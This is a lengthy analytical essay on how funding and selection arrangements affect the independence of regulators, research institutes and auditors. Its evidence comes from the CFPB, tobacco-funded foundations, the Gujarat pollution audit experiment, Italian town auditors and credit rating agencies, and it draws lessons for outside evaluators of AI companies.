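On December 30 Judge Amy Berman Jackson ruled that "earnings" meant all of the Federal Reserve's revenue. She had already blocked the dismissal of more than 1,400 workers at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), and she called the funding argument a "transparent attempt to starve" the bureau (Mealey's, *CFPB Firings Preliminary Injunction Clarified After En Banc Rehearing Granted*, 2026). Consumer Finance Monitor's *Why Judge Jackson Is Wrong* (2026) argues that the ruling misreads the statute and creates a constitutional problem of its own, because the Constitution gives Congress control over public spending.

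Vought then asked for $145 million to keep the bureau going through March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Mixed Messages on CFPB Set for Grilling by Full DC Court*. In June 2026, partly because the bureau's funding had changed, the full appeals court sent the case over the dismissals back to Jackson to consider whether to change or lift the order (Mealey's, 2026, *Divided D.C. Circuit Grants Limited Remand In CFPB Firings Injunction Appeal*).

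The case is a warning to anyone who designs a funding guarantee. No bank could have cut the bureau's income by leaving, and the bureau did not need a yearly vote. But its money still depended on a request from its director, and the president could choose an acting director who didn't want to make one. People who think the bureau had too much power may instead see this as voters regaining control of it through the politicians they elected.

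The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States, has a different weak point, its dependence on the Securities and Exchange Commission. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, most of the board's money comes from a compulsory levy on listed companies and brokers, so the audit firms it inspects can't reduce its income much. But the commission appoints the board's members and must approve its budget every year. A commission that wanted a weaker board could cut its budget, including its members' pay, while leaving the levy in place.

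Firms can also put political pressure on a regulator without touching its budget. *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions*, a study of US commercial and savings banks, found that regulators were 44.7% less likely to start enforcement action against banks that lobbied. The study used statistical methods meant to rule out the possibility that banks with fewer problems lobby more. The lobbying banks were riskier and performed worse than others, so it's unlikely that they had merely convinced regulators they were healthy. These regulators mostly had their own income, which evidently didn't protect them from political pressure.

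### Features of the better arrangements

Fees have funded both the OTS and the water regulators, so the label "fee-funded" is too broad to be very useful. Whether a firm can stop paying matters more. Any firm can punish its overseer by ending a voluntary fee, but if the fee is compulsory, the firm has only slower methods, such as lobbying for a change in the law.

Compulsory payment isn't enough if the firm can decide whom to pay. Every bank had to pay some regulator, but Countrywide could still offer its fees to the OTS. AI companies currently have even more freedom, since they can choose among evaluators or do without one. Removing the choice is probably the most valuable of these changes, because it also stops overseers from competing to be more accommodating. The drawback is that a firm with an incompetent regulator can't switch to a better one. The rotation of state and federal examiners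 suggests that adding a second overseer, also not chosen by the firm, could limit this problem.

A formula set in advance protects the amount of a regulator's income. If the law fixes a levy as a share of each firm's revenue, a regulator that publishes a damaging report in March knows what it will receive in April. The formula should also allow for growth in the regulator's work, or the industry can weaken the regulator by expanding faster than the regulator's budget.

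The FDA's experience is a reason to keep regulated firms out of fee negotiations. When fees expire every few years, the regulator needs a new agreement, and the industry can ask for something in return. If a levy instead continues until the legislature repeals it, firms that want a change have to persuade lawmakers to act. Regulators can still consult companies about wasteful delays, as long as the next budget doesn't depend on the companies' consent.

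None of these features would have protected the CFPB's budget from Congress, and perhaps none should in a democracy. But the law could have prevented the dispute over the director not requesting funds by requiring the Federal Reserve to pay the bureau a set amount on a set date, without a request.

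## Do endowed institutes stay free of their donors?

Research institutes can't charge a levy on the firms they study. Most depend on donations, and the industry with the most at stake in their findings is often the most willing to give. An endowment is supposed to solve this problem because the donor pays once and the institute can then publish what it likes. How well that works depends on how a donor's money influences research.

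### What sponsors' money does to findings

Medicine has the best evidence, because most clinical trial reports list their funders and many trials are similar enough to compare. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues, drew on 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

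Lundh and colleagues found that industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to find that the sponsor's product worked (margin of error 1.17 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). Both margins of error exclude 1, the value that would mean no difference. If 60 of every 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 76 of every 100 industry studies would report favourable results and about 80 would draw favourable conclusions. Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence on results as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. Only four papers compared findings about harm, too few to tell whether sponsorship affected them.

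Careless methods don't explain the gap. Industry studies did as well as others at assigning patients to treatments at random, keeping track of them and reporting all the planned outcomes. They did better at blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment). Lundh and colleagues concluded that industry sponsorship produces a bias that the standard checks for study quality miss.

Some of this bias seems to enter when researchers write up their work, since conclusions matched results less often in industry studies than in other studies. Much of the rest probably comes from decisions made before a trial begins. A company can test its drug against a placebo instead of the best rival drug, or choose the patients most likely to benefit, and still run the trial flawlessly. Another, more innocent possibility is that companies know their own products well and pay mostly for trials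 they expect to succeed.

*Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* found a similar pattern in reviews of research on artificially sweetened drinks and body weight. Three of the four reviews sponsored by the sweetener industry had favourable results, compared with one of 23 reviews without industry sponsorship. Yet serious weaknesses in method were about as common in both groups. Four reviews is a small sample, and 13 of the 23 didn't disclose their funding, so some of those may have had industry money too.

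Sharing the cost may help. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that 92% of trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor, compared with 80% of those that industry co-funded. But companies may prefer to share the cost of trials they are less sure about, which would produce the same difference without any bias.

For an institute, the choice of questions matters most. A donor who founds an institute can influence hundreds of questions by deciding what the institute is for, compared with one for the sponsor of a single study. An endowment protects the institute from later pressure but not from the founder's choice of purpose.

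### The Council for Tobacco Research

By the early 1950s, medical journals had published strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. In 1954 the chief executives of the biggest US tobacco companies and John W. Hill, the head of a public-relations company, founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* describes how Hill persuaded the executives that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it. They could use their money to bring more attention to scientists who doubted the link between smoking and disease.

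This strategy didn't require anyone to falsify data. A scientist who sincerely doubted that smoking caused cancer could take a grant, do honest work and still help create the impression that experts disagreed.

The 1998 settlement between US states and the tobacco companies dissolved the council along with two other industry bodies. According to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*, a 2006 court ruling also banned US-based tobacco companies from recreating such bodies. More than forty years of industry support hadn't made the council independent, because the companies had decided from the start what its research should achieve.

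The Truth Initiative, an American anti-smoking organisation, is also funded with tobacco money, but the companies agreed to pay it in the 1998 settlement to end lawsuits, not because they expected to like the work. As with the compulsory fees some regulators collect, the source of the money matters less than whether the payer can attach conditions or stop paying.

### A pledge with conditions

Philip Morris International, which sells cigarettes outside the United States, wasn't bound by the American litigation. In 2017 it promised $80 million a year for twelve years to a new research funder, the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. The foundation described itself in its governing documents as independent of the company.

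Van der Eijk, Bero and Malone (2019) examined those documents in *Philip Morris International-funded ‘Foundation for a Smoke-Free World’* and found several loopholes, especially in the rules on conflicts of interest. They thought that closing the loopholes wouldn't make the foundation independent, because its president, Derek Yach, had agreed its purpose with the company in private talks that the company paid for. Yach later wrote in a memoir that he spent two weeks with Philip Morris directors and researchers in the summer of 2017, "putting the finishing touches on who was going to be on the board". SEATCA's *The Sheep’s Clothing of Tobacco Giant Philip Morris*, an article on the site of an anti-tobacco campaign group, quotes the passage.

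The pledge also restricted what the foundation could study. *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs* (Legg, Clift and Gilmore, 2023) found that the money was conditional on a focus on "tobacco harm reduction", which means moving smokers to less harmful products such as e-cigarettes. In 38 countries, Philip Morris was already selling a device that heats tobacco instead of burning it. According to Tobacco Tactics, the McCabe Centre, which works on law and cancer, pointed out that changing the research priorities would have cost the foundation whatever remained of the $960 million. A director who came to believe that higher cigarette taxes would save more lives therefore could not have shifted the research to taxes without losing that money.

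Even so, the foundation didn't receive most of the money. Tobacco Tactics' *Foundation for a Smoke-Free World*, a page on a site run by tobacco researchers at the University of Bath, traces the yearly payments from the foundation's tax returns and agreements. They fell from $80 million in 2019 to $45 million in 2020, $40 million in 2021 and $17.5 million in 2022. Nothing suggests that Philip Morris was punishing the foundation for its findings, since the foundation had published little that the company would have disliked. But an institute that can lose nearly four-fifths of its income in three years has good reason to consider what its donor wants.

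The pledge's wording also weakened. The original agreement declared the foundation free from the company's "influence". In 2020 this became "improper influence", and a new clause allowed the foundation to exchange information with Philip Morris. BMJ's *The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World* (2021), an opinion article by Cohen, Gilmore and colleagues, treats the change as proof that the foundation wasn't independent. The clause alone doesn't prove that, because many funders talk to the institutes they support. But it made improper influence harder to detect, since ordinary contact with the company would no longer look suspicious.

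Legg and colleagues collected more than 700 items about the foundation's work between 2017 and 2021 and found some serious problems. In 2020 the journal *Drugs and Alcohol Today* published nine articles on the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, all by the foundation's staff or people it funded. The editor-in-chief and the guest editor both had financial links to the foundation that the journal didn't declare. The publisher later attached a warning to all nine about how the journal had handled them. The foundation also invited someone it funded to review a paper on an open publishing platform. That reviewer only praised the paper, while the other reviewer asked for several changes.

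Other parts of their evidence are weaker. Legg and colleagues started with a list of tactics that industries had used before and looked for matches, but didn't check how often independent researchers' work would also match. Their examples include surveys that ask smokers about their personal habits instead of about advertising, which many independent researchers might also do. They don't claim that the people involved meant to help the industry. Several of the foundation's critics also have a donor with strong views, Bloomberg Philanthropies, which funds efforts to reduce tobacco use. They disclose this, and it can't change what the pledge agreement says, but it is a reason to be a little more careful with their judgements about tone and motive.

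Philip Morris helped choose the institute's purpose and leaders before the institute existed. "Capture" may not be quite the right word for this case, because the company didn't have to turn an independent institute away from the public interest.

### One last payment

In autumn 2023 Philip Morris ended the yearly pledge with a final grant of $122.5 million, in addition to the $17.5 million it had paid in July. The final grant equaled seven years of payments at the latest rate and brought the total to $407 million, well under half of what the company had originally promised.

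The foundation's new chief executive, Cliff Douglas, had campaigned against tobacco for years. He described making the company "throw the money over the wall, turn around, and walk away", according to Vaping Post's *The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World Unveils New Name, Logo and Website* (2024). In an interview reported in Asian Trader's *Formerly Philip Morris-backed foundation severs ties with nicotine industry*, he argued that nobody needed to doubt the foundation's independence any longer. The foundation changed its name to Global Action to End Smoking in May 2024.

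Global Action now lives on its investments, but it seems to be spending the capital as well as the income, which an endowed institute would avoid. According to the accounts summarised in Tobacco Tactics' *Global Action to End Smoking*, it received about $5.7 million in interest and dividends in 2025, while its total assets fell from $129.3 million to $115.4 million. If the market value of its investments barely changed, it spent almost $20 million, more than three times its investment income. At this rate the money would run out around the end of 2032. To spend as much every year without using up its capital, Global Action would need about $420 million, slightly more than Philip Morris paid it in total.

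Global Action will have to shrink or find new donors. It states that it doesn't seek or accept money from tobacco companies, but its bylaws don't forbid doing so. An institute that may need its former donor again in six years has some reason to avoid offending that donor now. A permanent endowment wouldn't create this problem, and neither would a fund meant to run out, if the institute planned to close when the money was gone.

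After the final payment, the company could no longer cut the money, so any later change in Global Action's work would be informative. So far there are few signs of change. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Name Change Doesn’t Change the Facts* (May 2024) argued that Global Action's work remained fully aligned with Philip Morris's interests. Grants awarded under the old name have continued. Global Action has also filed a brief with the US Supreme Court in a case about flavoured e-cigarettes and held an event in New York on harm reduction and quitting smoking.

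Global Action's staff may simply believe in harm reduction and would promote it whoever paid them. They could also be right, and Legg and colleagues deliberately take no position on whether the newer products reduce the harm from smoking. But Philip Morris may also not have needed to threaten people it had helped select. Similarly, Shepherd's study of American judges found that those chosen by legislatures kept favouring the government even in their last term. Global Action would better show its independence by publishing a finding that clearly hurt Philip Morris, such as evidence that heated tobacco keeps people smoking who would otherwise have quit.

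The change in funding also did little to restore trust. In June 2024 the World Health Organization repeated that it would not work with the organisation and advised governments not to either. Before the split, the charity BRAC Bangladesh had said it would return the foundation's money, and the University of Cape Town had decided not to take any more. The origin of an endowment can make the research it funds less useful even when the donor has really gone, because the people who should use the research may refuse to read it.

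### Two sponsors with different interests

The Health Effects Institute, an American nonprofit that studies air pollution, has a better claim to independence than Global Action, even though it has almost no endowment and gets much of its money from companies that its findings can hurt. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the car industry have paid for its main programme since 1980, and the institute needs them to renew their support every five years.

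The Health Effects Institute's *Strategic Research Plan 2025–2030* (2025) describes how the institute tries to limit its sponsors' influence. Sponsors approve the members of its board, but no member may be affiliated with a sponsor. The board appoints scientists who choose and oversee the studies. A separate committee examines each finished study and writes a commentary, which the institute publishes alongside the study. Independent auditors check some studies partway through, particularly those likely to affect regulation. The institute has committed to publishing all its results and the underlying data, except confidential information such as patients' details, and it never recommends policies.

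These rules address the problem that Lundh and colleagues found. Carmakers can suggest a question, but they can't choose the study that answers it or suppress the result. Readers can also compare a researcher's conclusions with the committee's commentary, which makes an overly favorable conclusion easier to spot.

The best-known test of this system came in 2000, when the institute published its reanalysis of two large studies that had linked fine particles in the air to earlier deaths. The government had relied on the studies for new air-quality standards in 1997, and lawmakers and industry groups questioned whether they were reliable. The reanalysis confirmed the original findings, according to Health Effects Institute's *Annual Report 2025* (2025). Industry had helped to pay for an organisation that then strengthened the case for regulating industry. However, this is only one case, and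 the institute itself chose to highlight it.

The arrangement works partly because the sponsors usually want different things. If the institute slanted a report to please carmakers, it could lose the agency's money, and the reverse is also true. That protection weakens if one sponsor pays much more than the other, or if a government comes to want looser standards, as the industry does.

The first of these may already be happening. Between the years ending in June 2024 and June 2025, the agency's grants for the air-pollution programme fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million, while industry's contributions stayed at about $5.3 million. If most of the industry money went to the same programme, industry's share of their combined funding rose from about 55% to 70%. The agency's total support didn't fall, because it gave more to the institute's separate energy research programme. The institute's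 investments of $6.5 million would cover about five months of spending, so losing either sponsor would hurt it badly.

| Institution | Source and form of money | Choice of leaders | Published work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council for Tobacco Research | Tobacco companies' voluntary support | Companies' chief executives founded it with a public-relations adviser | Research that drew attention away from the harms of smoking |
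| Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, until 2023 | Yearly pledge from one company, which cut it repeatedly | President agreed plans for the board with the company | Mostly research and opinion favouring harm reduction |
| Global Action to End Smoking, since 2024 | Lump sum from the same company, now invested | New chief executive arrived as the company left | Grants and advocacy on quitting and harm reduction |
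| Health Effects Institute | Government and industry, renewed every five years | Sponsors approve directors, who can't be affiliated with them | All results, with independent commentary |

### How thin the evidence is

None of these institutions is a good test of an endowment. Global Action comes closest, but it has had its lump sum for only three years, is spending it, and inherited its purpose from a tobacco company. Its record can't show what would happen to an institute that began with an honest purpose and had enough capital to last. The Truth Initiative is also a poor test, because its money came from a legal settlement, not from a donor who hoped for favourable research.

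The medical studies don't fill this gap because they compare research by who paid for it, not by whether the payer could stop. They count a trial as industry-sponsored whether the company paid in full before it started or paid month by month. The bias that Lundh and colleagues measured could therefore come from fear of losing money, the choice of questions or the choice of researchers. An endowment would directly help only with the first.

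None of the research described here follows endowed institutes and similar ones that depend on yearly grants, all working on the same subject, to compare how often each publishes findings that hurt its donors. Such a study would be useful, but it could still mislead, because donors may give endowments mainly to institutes they already trust to agree with them. The best evidence would come from institutes endowed for reasons unrelated to their views, and there may be too few of those to study. The case for endowments therefore rests mostly on reasoning about incentives, which is fairly strong where the threat is a cut in funding but weak where the donor picked the staff.

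### Freedom from scrutiny

Every five years, the Health Effects Institute has to persuade its sponsors that its work is worth paying for. The sponsors can then press for convenient findings, but they can also ask why a study is late or why nobody has used recent reports. An endowed institute may never be asked such questions. If Global Action spent its remaining $115 million on poor research, it would have no major donor, voters or customers to object.

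An endowment could also let an institute's managers make themselves comfortable. They can raise salaries, add staff or save more than the institute needs without losing next year's funding. Donors don't always prevent this, and a company that benefits from an institute's publicity is unlikely to object to spending on it. In 2019, when Philip Morris was still funding it, the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World spent almost a third of its $80 million budget on salaries, public relations and legal fees, according to the BMJ.

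Disclosure laws provide some of the missing scrutiny. Most of what outsiders know about Global Action's money comes from the tax returns it has to publish. A tax return shows which bonds an institute owns and how much it gave to a hospital in New York, but not whether the hospital's project was any good.

Outside scientists can judge that, and an endowed institute could adopt the Health Effects Institute's review committee, audits and open data without taking on sponsors. Its founding documents would have to require these checks, since an institute that can drop its reviewers will be most tempted to do so after a bad review. The documents could also let the reviewers recommend replacing a director but bar anyone from reducing the endowment.

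### What the endowment owns

An endowment's investments can recreate the dependence that the endowment was supposed to remove. At the end of 2024, Global Action had $121.5 million in US corporate bonds, including bonds from oil and weapons companies. These hardly matter to an institute that works on smoking, but the oil bonds would be a problem for one that studied air pollution. Oil shares would be a bigger problem, because a shareholder loses money whenever bad news lowers the share price, while a bondholder receives the same interest as long as the company can pay.

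Global Action's rule on personal conflicts of interest is too loose to catch most of them. It requires people to disclose a stake in a tobacco or nicotine company only if they own 5% or more of it. Tobacco Tactics points out that even 1% of a major tobacco company could be worth over a billion dollars. Somebody with $10 million in Philip Morris shares would have an obvious interest in the institute's findings but wouldn't have to disclose the shares.

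Even a broad share index includes the industry under study. Suppose an institute that evaluates AI models has $100 million and spends 5% of it each year. It then publishes evidence that a safeguard used by the whole industry doesn't work, and AI companies' shares fall by a tenth. The loss depends on what the institute owns:

| Investment | Loss of capital | Loss of yearly spending |
|---|---|---|
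| Government bonds | None | None |
| Broad share index, one-fifth in AI companies | $2 million | $100,000 |
| Shares in a single AI company | $10 million | $500,000 |

These numbers are invented and hold other investments constant. Losing $100,000 from a yearly budget of $5 million is unlikely to change what a careful evaluator writes. It could still matter to the trustees, who may see the whole $2 million disappear in a week and know which report caused it.

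The institute could avoid the loss by holding government bonds, but they usually earn less than shares over long periods, so it would need more capital to do the same work. An index fund that leaves out AI companies would be cheaper but would protect the institute only partly, because other companies also depend on AI, including chipmakers, data centre builders and electricity suppliers.

The form of the original gift also affects an institute's independence. Some philanthropists who fund AI evaluation may prefer to give shares in AI companies instead of cash. This does little harm if the institute can sell the shares at once. But if the donor requires the institute to keep them, its income is tied to the company it is supposed to examine, even though nobody can withdraw the gift.

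## What changes when an audited firm no longer chooses and pays its auditor?

Few auditors have an endowment, so most depend on fees from the firms they audit. Those firms usually choose their auditors, as AI companies now choose their outside evaluators. Governments have seldom changed this arrangement, so researchers have had few chances to study what happens when a firm can no longer choose its auditor. The best evidence comes from factories in western India.

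### Smoke readings just below the limit

In 1995 farmers in the Indian state of Gujarat went to court because the government hadn't stopped factories from dumping waste into an irrigation canal. The High Court ordered outside audits of polluting plants in response, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which supported research on the audits. An auditor visited each plant in three seasons of the year, measured its air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

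The plants chose and paid their auditors, under safeguards that looked strict. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, no audit firm could examine the same plant more than three years in a row, and the board could ban an auditor for false reports. But the average fee was about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), while the visits, samples and laboratory tests for a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors can't have been doing all the work.

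Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative together with the board. They took all 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities that had to file this kind of audit and randomly assigned about half to a new system, in which a lottery assigned the auditors and a central fund paid them a flat 45,000 rupees. Staff from engineering colleges did back-checks, unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, typically ten days after the auditor. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how well their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

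Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old system without warning their auditors. Auditors under that system had reported that 93% of plants kept the particles in their boiler smoke within the legal limit, with 73% in a narrow band just below it. The back-checks found only 19% in that band and 59% above the limit.

| Measure | Plants that chose their auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
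|---|---|---|
| Audits that put smoke particles at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-checks that found them there | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Plants knew when an audit was coming, so some may have burned less fuel or run their filters that day, which would make even an honest reading lower than the back-check. But plants in both groups could do this, and it wouldn't put so many readings in the same narrow band. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had, which suggests auditors wrote down a safe number instead of measuring.

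Plants with assigned auditors then polluted less. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network to which Duflo and colleagues belong, reports a 28% fall and mentions both air and water. In the original paper, the fall for all pollutants combined was statistically significant at the 5% level, but the fall in water pollution alone was only borderline significant, and the much smaller fall in air pollution could easily be due to chance. The overall estimate also depends heavily on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. It shrinks by between a third and a half when the most extreme readings are capped, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were real.

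Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from an accurate report. The board threatened to close plants or ordered their power cut off in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was less than 50% over the limit. Plants slightly over the limit therefore had little reason to clean up even when audits were accurate, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose.

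### Which part of the package worked?

Plants in the new system got the lottery, the flat fee and the back-checks together, and the sample was too small to test each separately. The experiment therefore can't show how much difference it makes just to stop a firm from choosing its auditor, though some of the data help narrow down the explanations.

Nine audit firms worked under both systems at the same time in the first year, and 15 did in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new system than under the old one. This makes it unlikely that the new system simply attracted more honest firms. It also counts against the idea that extra income made auditors more careful in general, since they would then have been more careful at all their plants. A firm could have sent its most careful team to the plants with back-checks,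 but that would also be a response to the incentives.

The timing of the accuracy pay also suggests that a secure income was not enough to make every auditor report accurately. In the first year, auditors earned the same however accurate they were, yet those in the new system reported more pollution from the start. Their reported levels then drifted down, probably in part because plants were getting cleaner. When accuracy began to affect pay at the start of the second year, their reported levels jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation, while those under the old system hardly moved. If nothing else changed at that moment, some auditors must still have been under-reporting pollution after a year of assigned clients, flat fees and back-checks.

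Back-checks may also help when the client still chooses and pays the auditor, though the evidence for this is weaker. When the colleges began to visit plants under the old system, audit firms whose clients had recently been visited became more accurate at other plants under that system. Duflo and colleagues call this result tentative, but it makes sense, because an auditor who learns that someone may repeat the measurements has a new reason to take them.

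High pay probably explains less than it seems to. The new fee was 21,000 rupees above the old average, but taking the samples properly added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs. On average, an honest auditor in the new system made slightly less profit than one who had invented the numbers in the old one. The fee had to cover the cost of honest work, but it wasn't the large premium in Becker and Stigler's theory. And an auditor who expected no back-check could have kept the whole increase and gone on inventing numbers. Consistent with this, higher wages reduced corruption in hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high, according to a 2003 study by Di Tella and Schargrodsky that Duflo and colleagues cite.

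### Gujarat kept the lottery and dropped the back-checks

The board's leaders approved the lottery, fixed fees and back-checks in 2012, but they needed the High Court's permission, which came only in 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, and plants pay a fixed fee. As of 2019 the back-checks had not started, and the board's own officials were reviewing audit reports. A former official told 3ie that the board had adopted only the "practicable" suggestions.

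Critics expected roughly this. The blogger gulzar05 argued in *The plumbing of third party audits* (2017) that auditing the auditors takes more supervision than a weak public body can provide, and that committed researchers had made it look easier than it was. The blogger thought a test of assigned auditors without back-checks would have been more useful to officials. The complaint seems fair, because Gujarat now runs a version of the system that the experiment never tested. That version may well be better than the old system, but the board has given up the back-checks that exposed the false readings.

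Elsewhere in India, officials in Odisha and Andhra Pradesh studied the idea but changed nothing. In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national *Environment Audit Rules*, which call for registered auditors to be assigned to projects at random. The rules leave audit fees to later guidelines, and one clause still refers to audits that a project's owner assigns. If the ministry reads that clause broadly, firms could again choose their auditors. When an auditor and a government official disagree, the rules make the official's report final, so pressure on officials could undo an honest audit.

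### Italian towns that lost their choice of auditor

Italy tested this on a much larger scale. Until 2012, the mayor of an Italian town in effect chose the accountant who audited the town's budget. A law passed during the 2011 debt crisis replaced this choice with a lottery, which began in each town when the current auditor's three-year term ran out. Those dates had nothing to do with the reform, so researchers could compare towns that switched early with similar towns that switched later. The towns still paid the auditors, within narrow national limits that the reform did not change, so Italy comes closer than Gujarat to isolating the effect of who chooses the auditor.

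Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, found that the reform broke many personal ties. Before it, 57% of auditors got a second term and 31% lived in the town they audited. Both figures fell to about 1% or less. The share of auditors who shared a surname with a local politician fell from 7% to 1%. Towns then increased their budget surpluses by 8% and their debt repayments by 9%, mostly by collecting property tax on buildings they had previously missed, without raising tax rates.

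The improvement was larger in towns whose last hand-picked auditor had been in a first term and could still be reappointed. Vannutelli treats this as suggestive evidence that the hope of reappointment had made auditors lenient. Similarly, American state judges leaned towards whoever would decide on their next term.

However, Barone, Conti and colleagues (2020) found in *Auditors’ Conflict of Interest* that towns' reported finances got worse after the same reform. They think the new auditors were exposing problems that the old ones had helped to hide. In central and southern Italy, where the deterioration was concentrated, the first digits of the numbers in towns' accounts also moved closer to the pattern that statisticians expect of genuine figures.

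The two studies measured surpluses differently. Vannutelli left out transfers from other levels of government and interest on old debts. Barone and colleagues also compared the reformed towns with towns in five regions that the law didn't cover. Vannutelli excluded those towns because their regions set their own budget rules. Both studies are consistent with auditors becoming less lenient, but they can't both be right about the towns' surpluses unless these differences explain the gap. In Gujarat, back-checks settled this kind of question by showing how much pollution there was, but neither Italian study had a second audit of the same accounts to compare with the first.

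| System | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | Almost nobody |
| Gujarat experiment | Lottery | Central fund | Engineering colleges, on site |
| Gujarat since 2015 | Lottery | The plant, at a fixed price | Officials, from reports |
| Italian towns since 2012 | Lottery | The town, within national limits | National Court of Auditors, from documents |

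The Italian results suggest that an auditor can become more independent while the client still pays, as long as the client can't choose, reappoint or significantly reward the auditor. Mayors evidently valued the choice, since in 2019 large towns won back the right to appoint the heads of their audit committees in negotiations.

### When bond issuers began to pay

Credit ratings offer a test of the opposite change, in which a rating agency began to depend financially on the companies it rated. A credit rating is an estimate of how likely a borrower is to repay. Until 1974, Standard & Poor's (S&P) sold its ratings of corporate bonds to investors. It then began charging the companies that issued the bonds, as its rival Moody's had done four years earlier.

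*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds from 1971 to 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average rise, a fifth of a rating category, lowered a typical issuer's interest bill by about $51,000 a year.

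S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought it higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a good rating. A conflict of interest explains this pattern better than the possibility that the higher ratings were better informed because issuers who pay may share more confidential information. The pattern doesn't rule out that possibility, though, because issuers with more to gain also had more reason to share information.

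Having investors pay for credit ratings instead would still leave a conflict of interest, because investors who own a bond want a high rating and those betting against it want a low one. In an experiment summarised in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), participants' ratings favoured their investor client's position. This bias was smaller when the rated company had sophisticated investors who could scrutinise the rating.

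*Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compares three agencies that charge issuers with Egan-Jones, which charges investors. Neither method of payment consistently produced stricter or more accurate ratings. S&P's ratings were stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones's, while those of Fitch, which also charges issuers, were less strict and no more accurate. This doesn't contradict the findings about 1974, which concern one agency before and after a change. Different agencies also vary in their staff, methods and access to information, which can easily outweigh the effect of who pays.

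Adding a competing auditor paid by someone else may help more than changing who pays the existing one. Xia (2014), in the *Journal of Financial Economics*, found that S&P's ratings responded more closely to a company's credit risk once Egan-Jones also began rating it. S&P still took its fees from issuers, but investors could now compare its rating with another one. Egan-Jones decided which companies to cover and when, so it may have picked companies whose risks were already attracting attention. With that caveat, the result resembles those from American banks, where state and federal examiners take turns, and from Gujarat's back-checks. In all three cases, a second opinion made it harder to bias the first.

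### Bias without a deal

When firms choose their own auditors, lenient auditors can gain clients without anyone asking for a favour, just because firms are quicker to leave an auditor who gives them bad news. Imagine 200 firms, half with strict auditors and half with lenient ones, where all the auditors sincerely believe in their own standards. Each year, 20% of the firms with strict auditors and 5% of those with lenient ones switch to a new auditor picked at random. After five years the strict auditors have 35% of the clients instead of 50%, and in the long run they have 20%, even though no auditor has changed an opinion or discussed one with a client.

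A young auditor who sees strict colleagues lose clients may also learn to give clients the benefit of the doubt, and come to regard this as good judgement. In *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (1997), which Duflo and colleagues cite, Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein argued that auditors who are deeply involved in their clients' interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. On this view, most auditors see the evidence from the client's side without noticing, rather than deciding to mislead anyone.

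Double-checking is one way this could happen. Suppose an AI model's safeguard is faulty, but a test run once misses the fault 20% of the time. If the evaluator trusts a good result but, to be fair to the company, reruns the test after a bad one and accepts the second result, the faulty safeguard passes 36% of the time. The rerun looks like extra care, and the evaluator could describe every step truthfully.

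Penalties do little against a bias the auditor can't see, as with Kwak's cultural capture. Back-checks would still reveal it, as long as the people repeating the work have no tie to the client. Deciding on the number of reruns before seeing any results also helps. Assigning auditors at random for a fixed fee removes much of their reason to see things from the client's side, consciously or not.

The Gujarat experiment is only weak evidence about this kind of bias, because an auditor who makes up a reading without taking a sample does so knowingly. The results show that incentives can greatly reduce deliberate falsification, but not how quickly honest auditors would lose a habit of sympathy for their clients.

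### The case for client-paid auditing

Defenders of the usual arrangement can argue that an audit is worth buying only if others believe it. On this view, firms will eventually stop buying audits from an auditor who approves everyone, so the market should reward honesty without assigning auditors by lottery. Gujarat's audit market allows a direct test of this argument. In *What Does Reputation Buy?*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that some auditors performed well even though the market was mostly corrupt. These auditors seemed to earn more than others, although the estimates are imprecise, and their clients received fewer costly penalties from the regulator.

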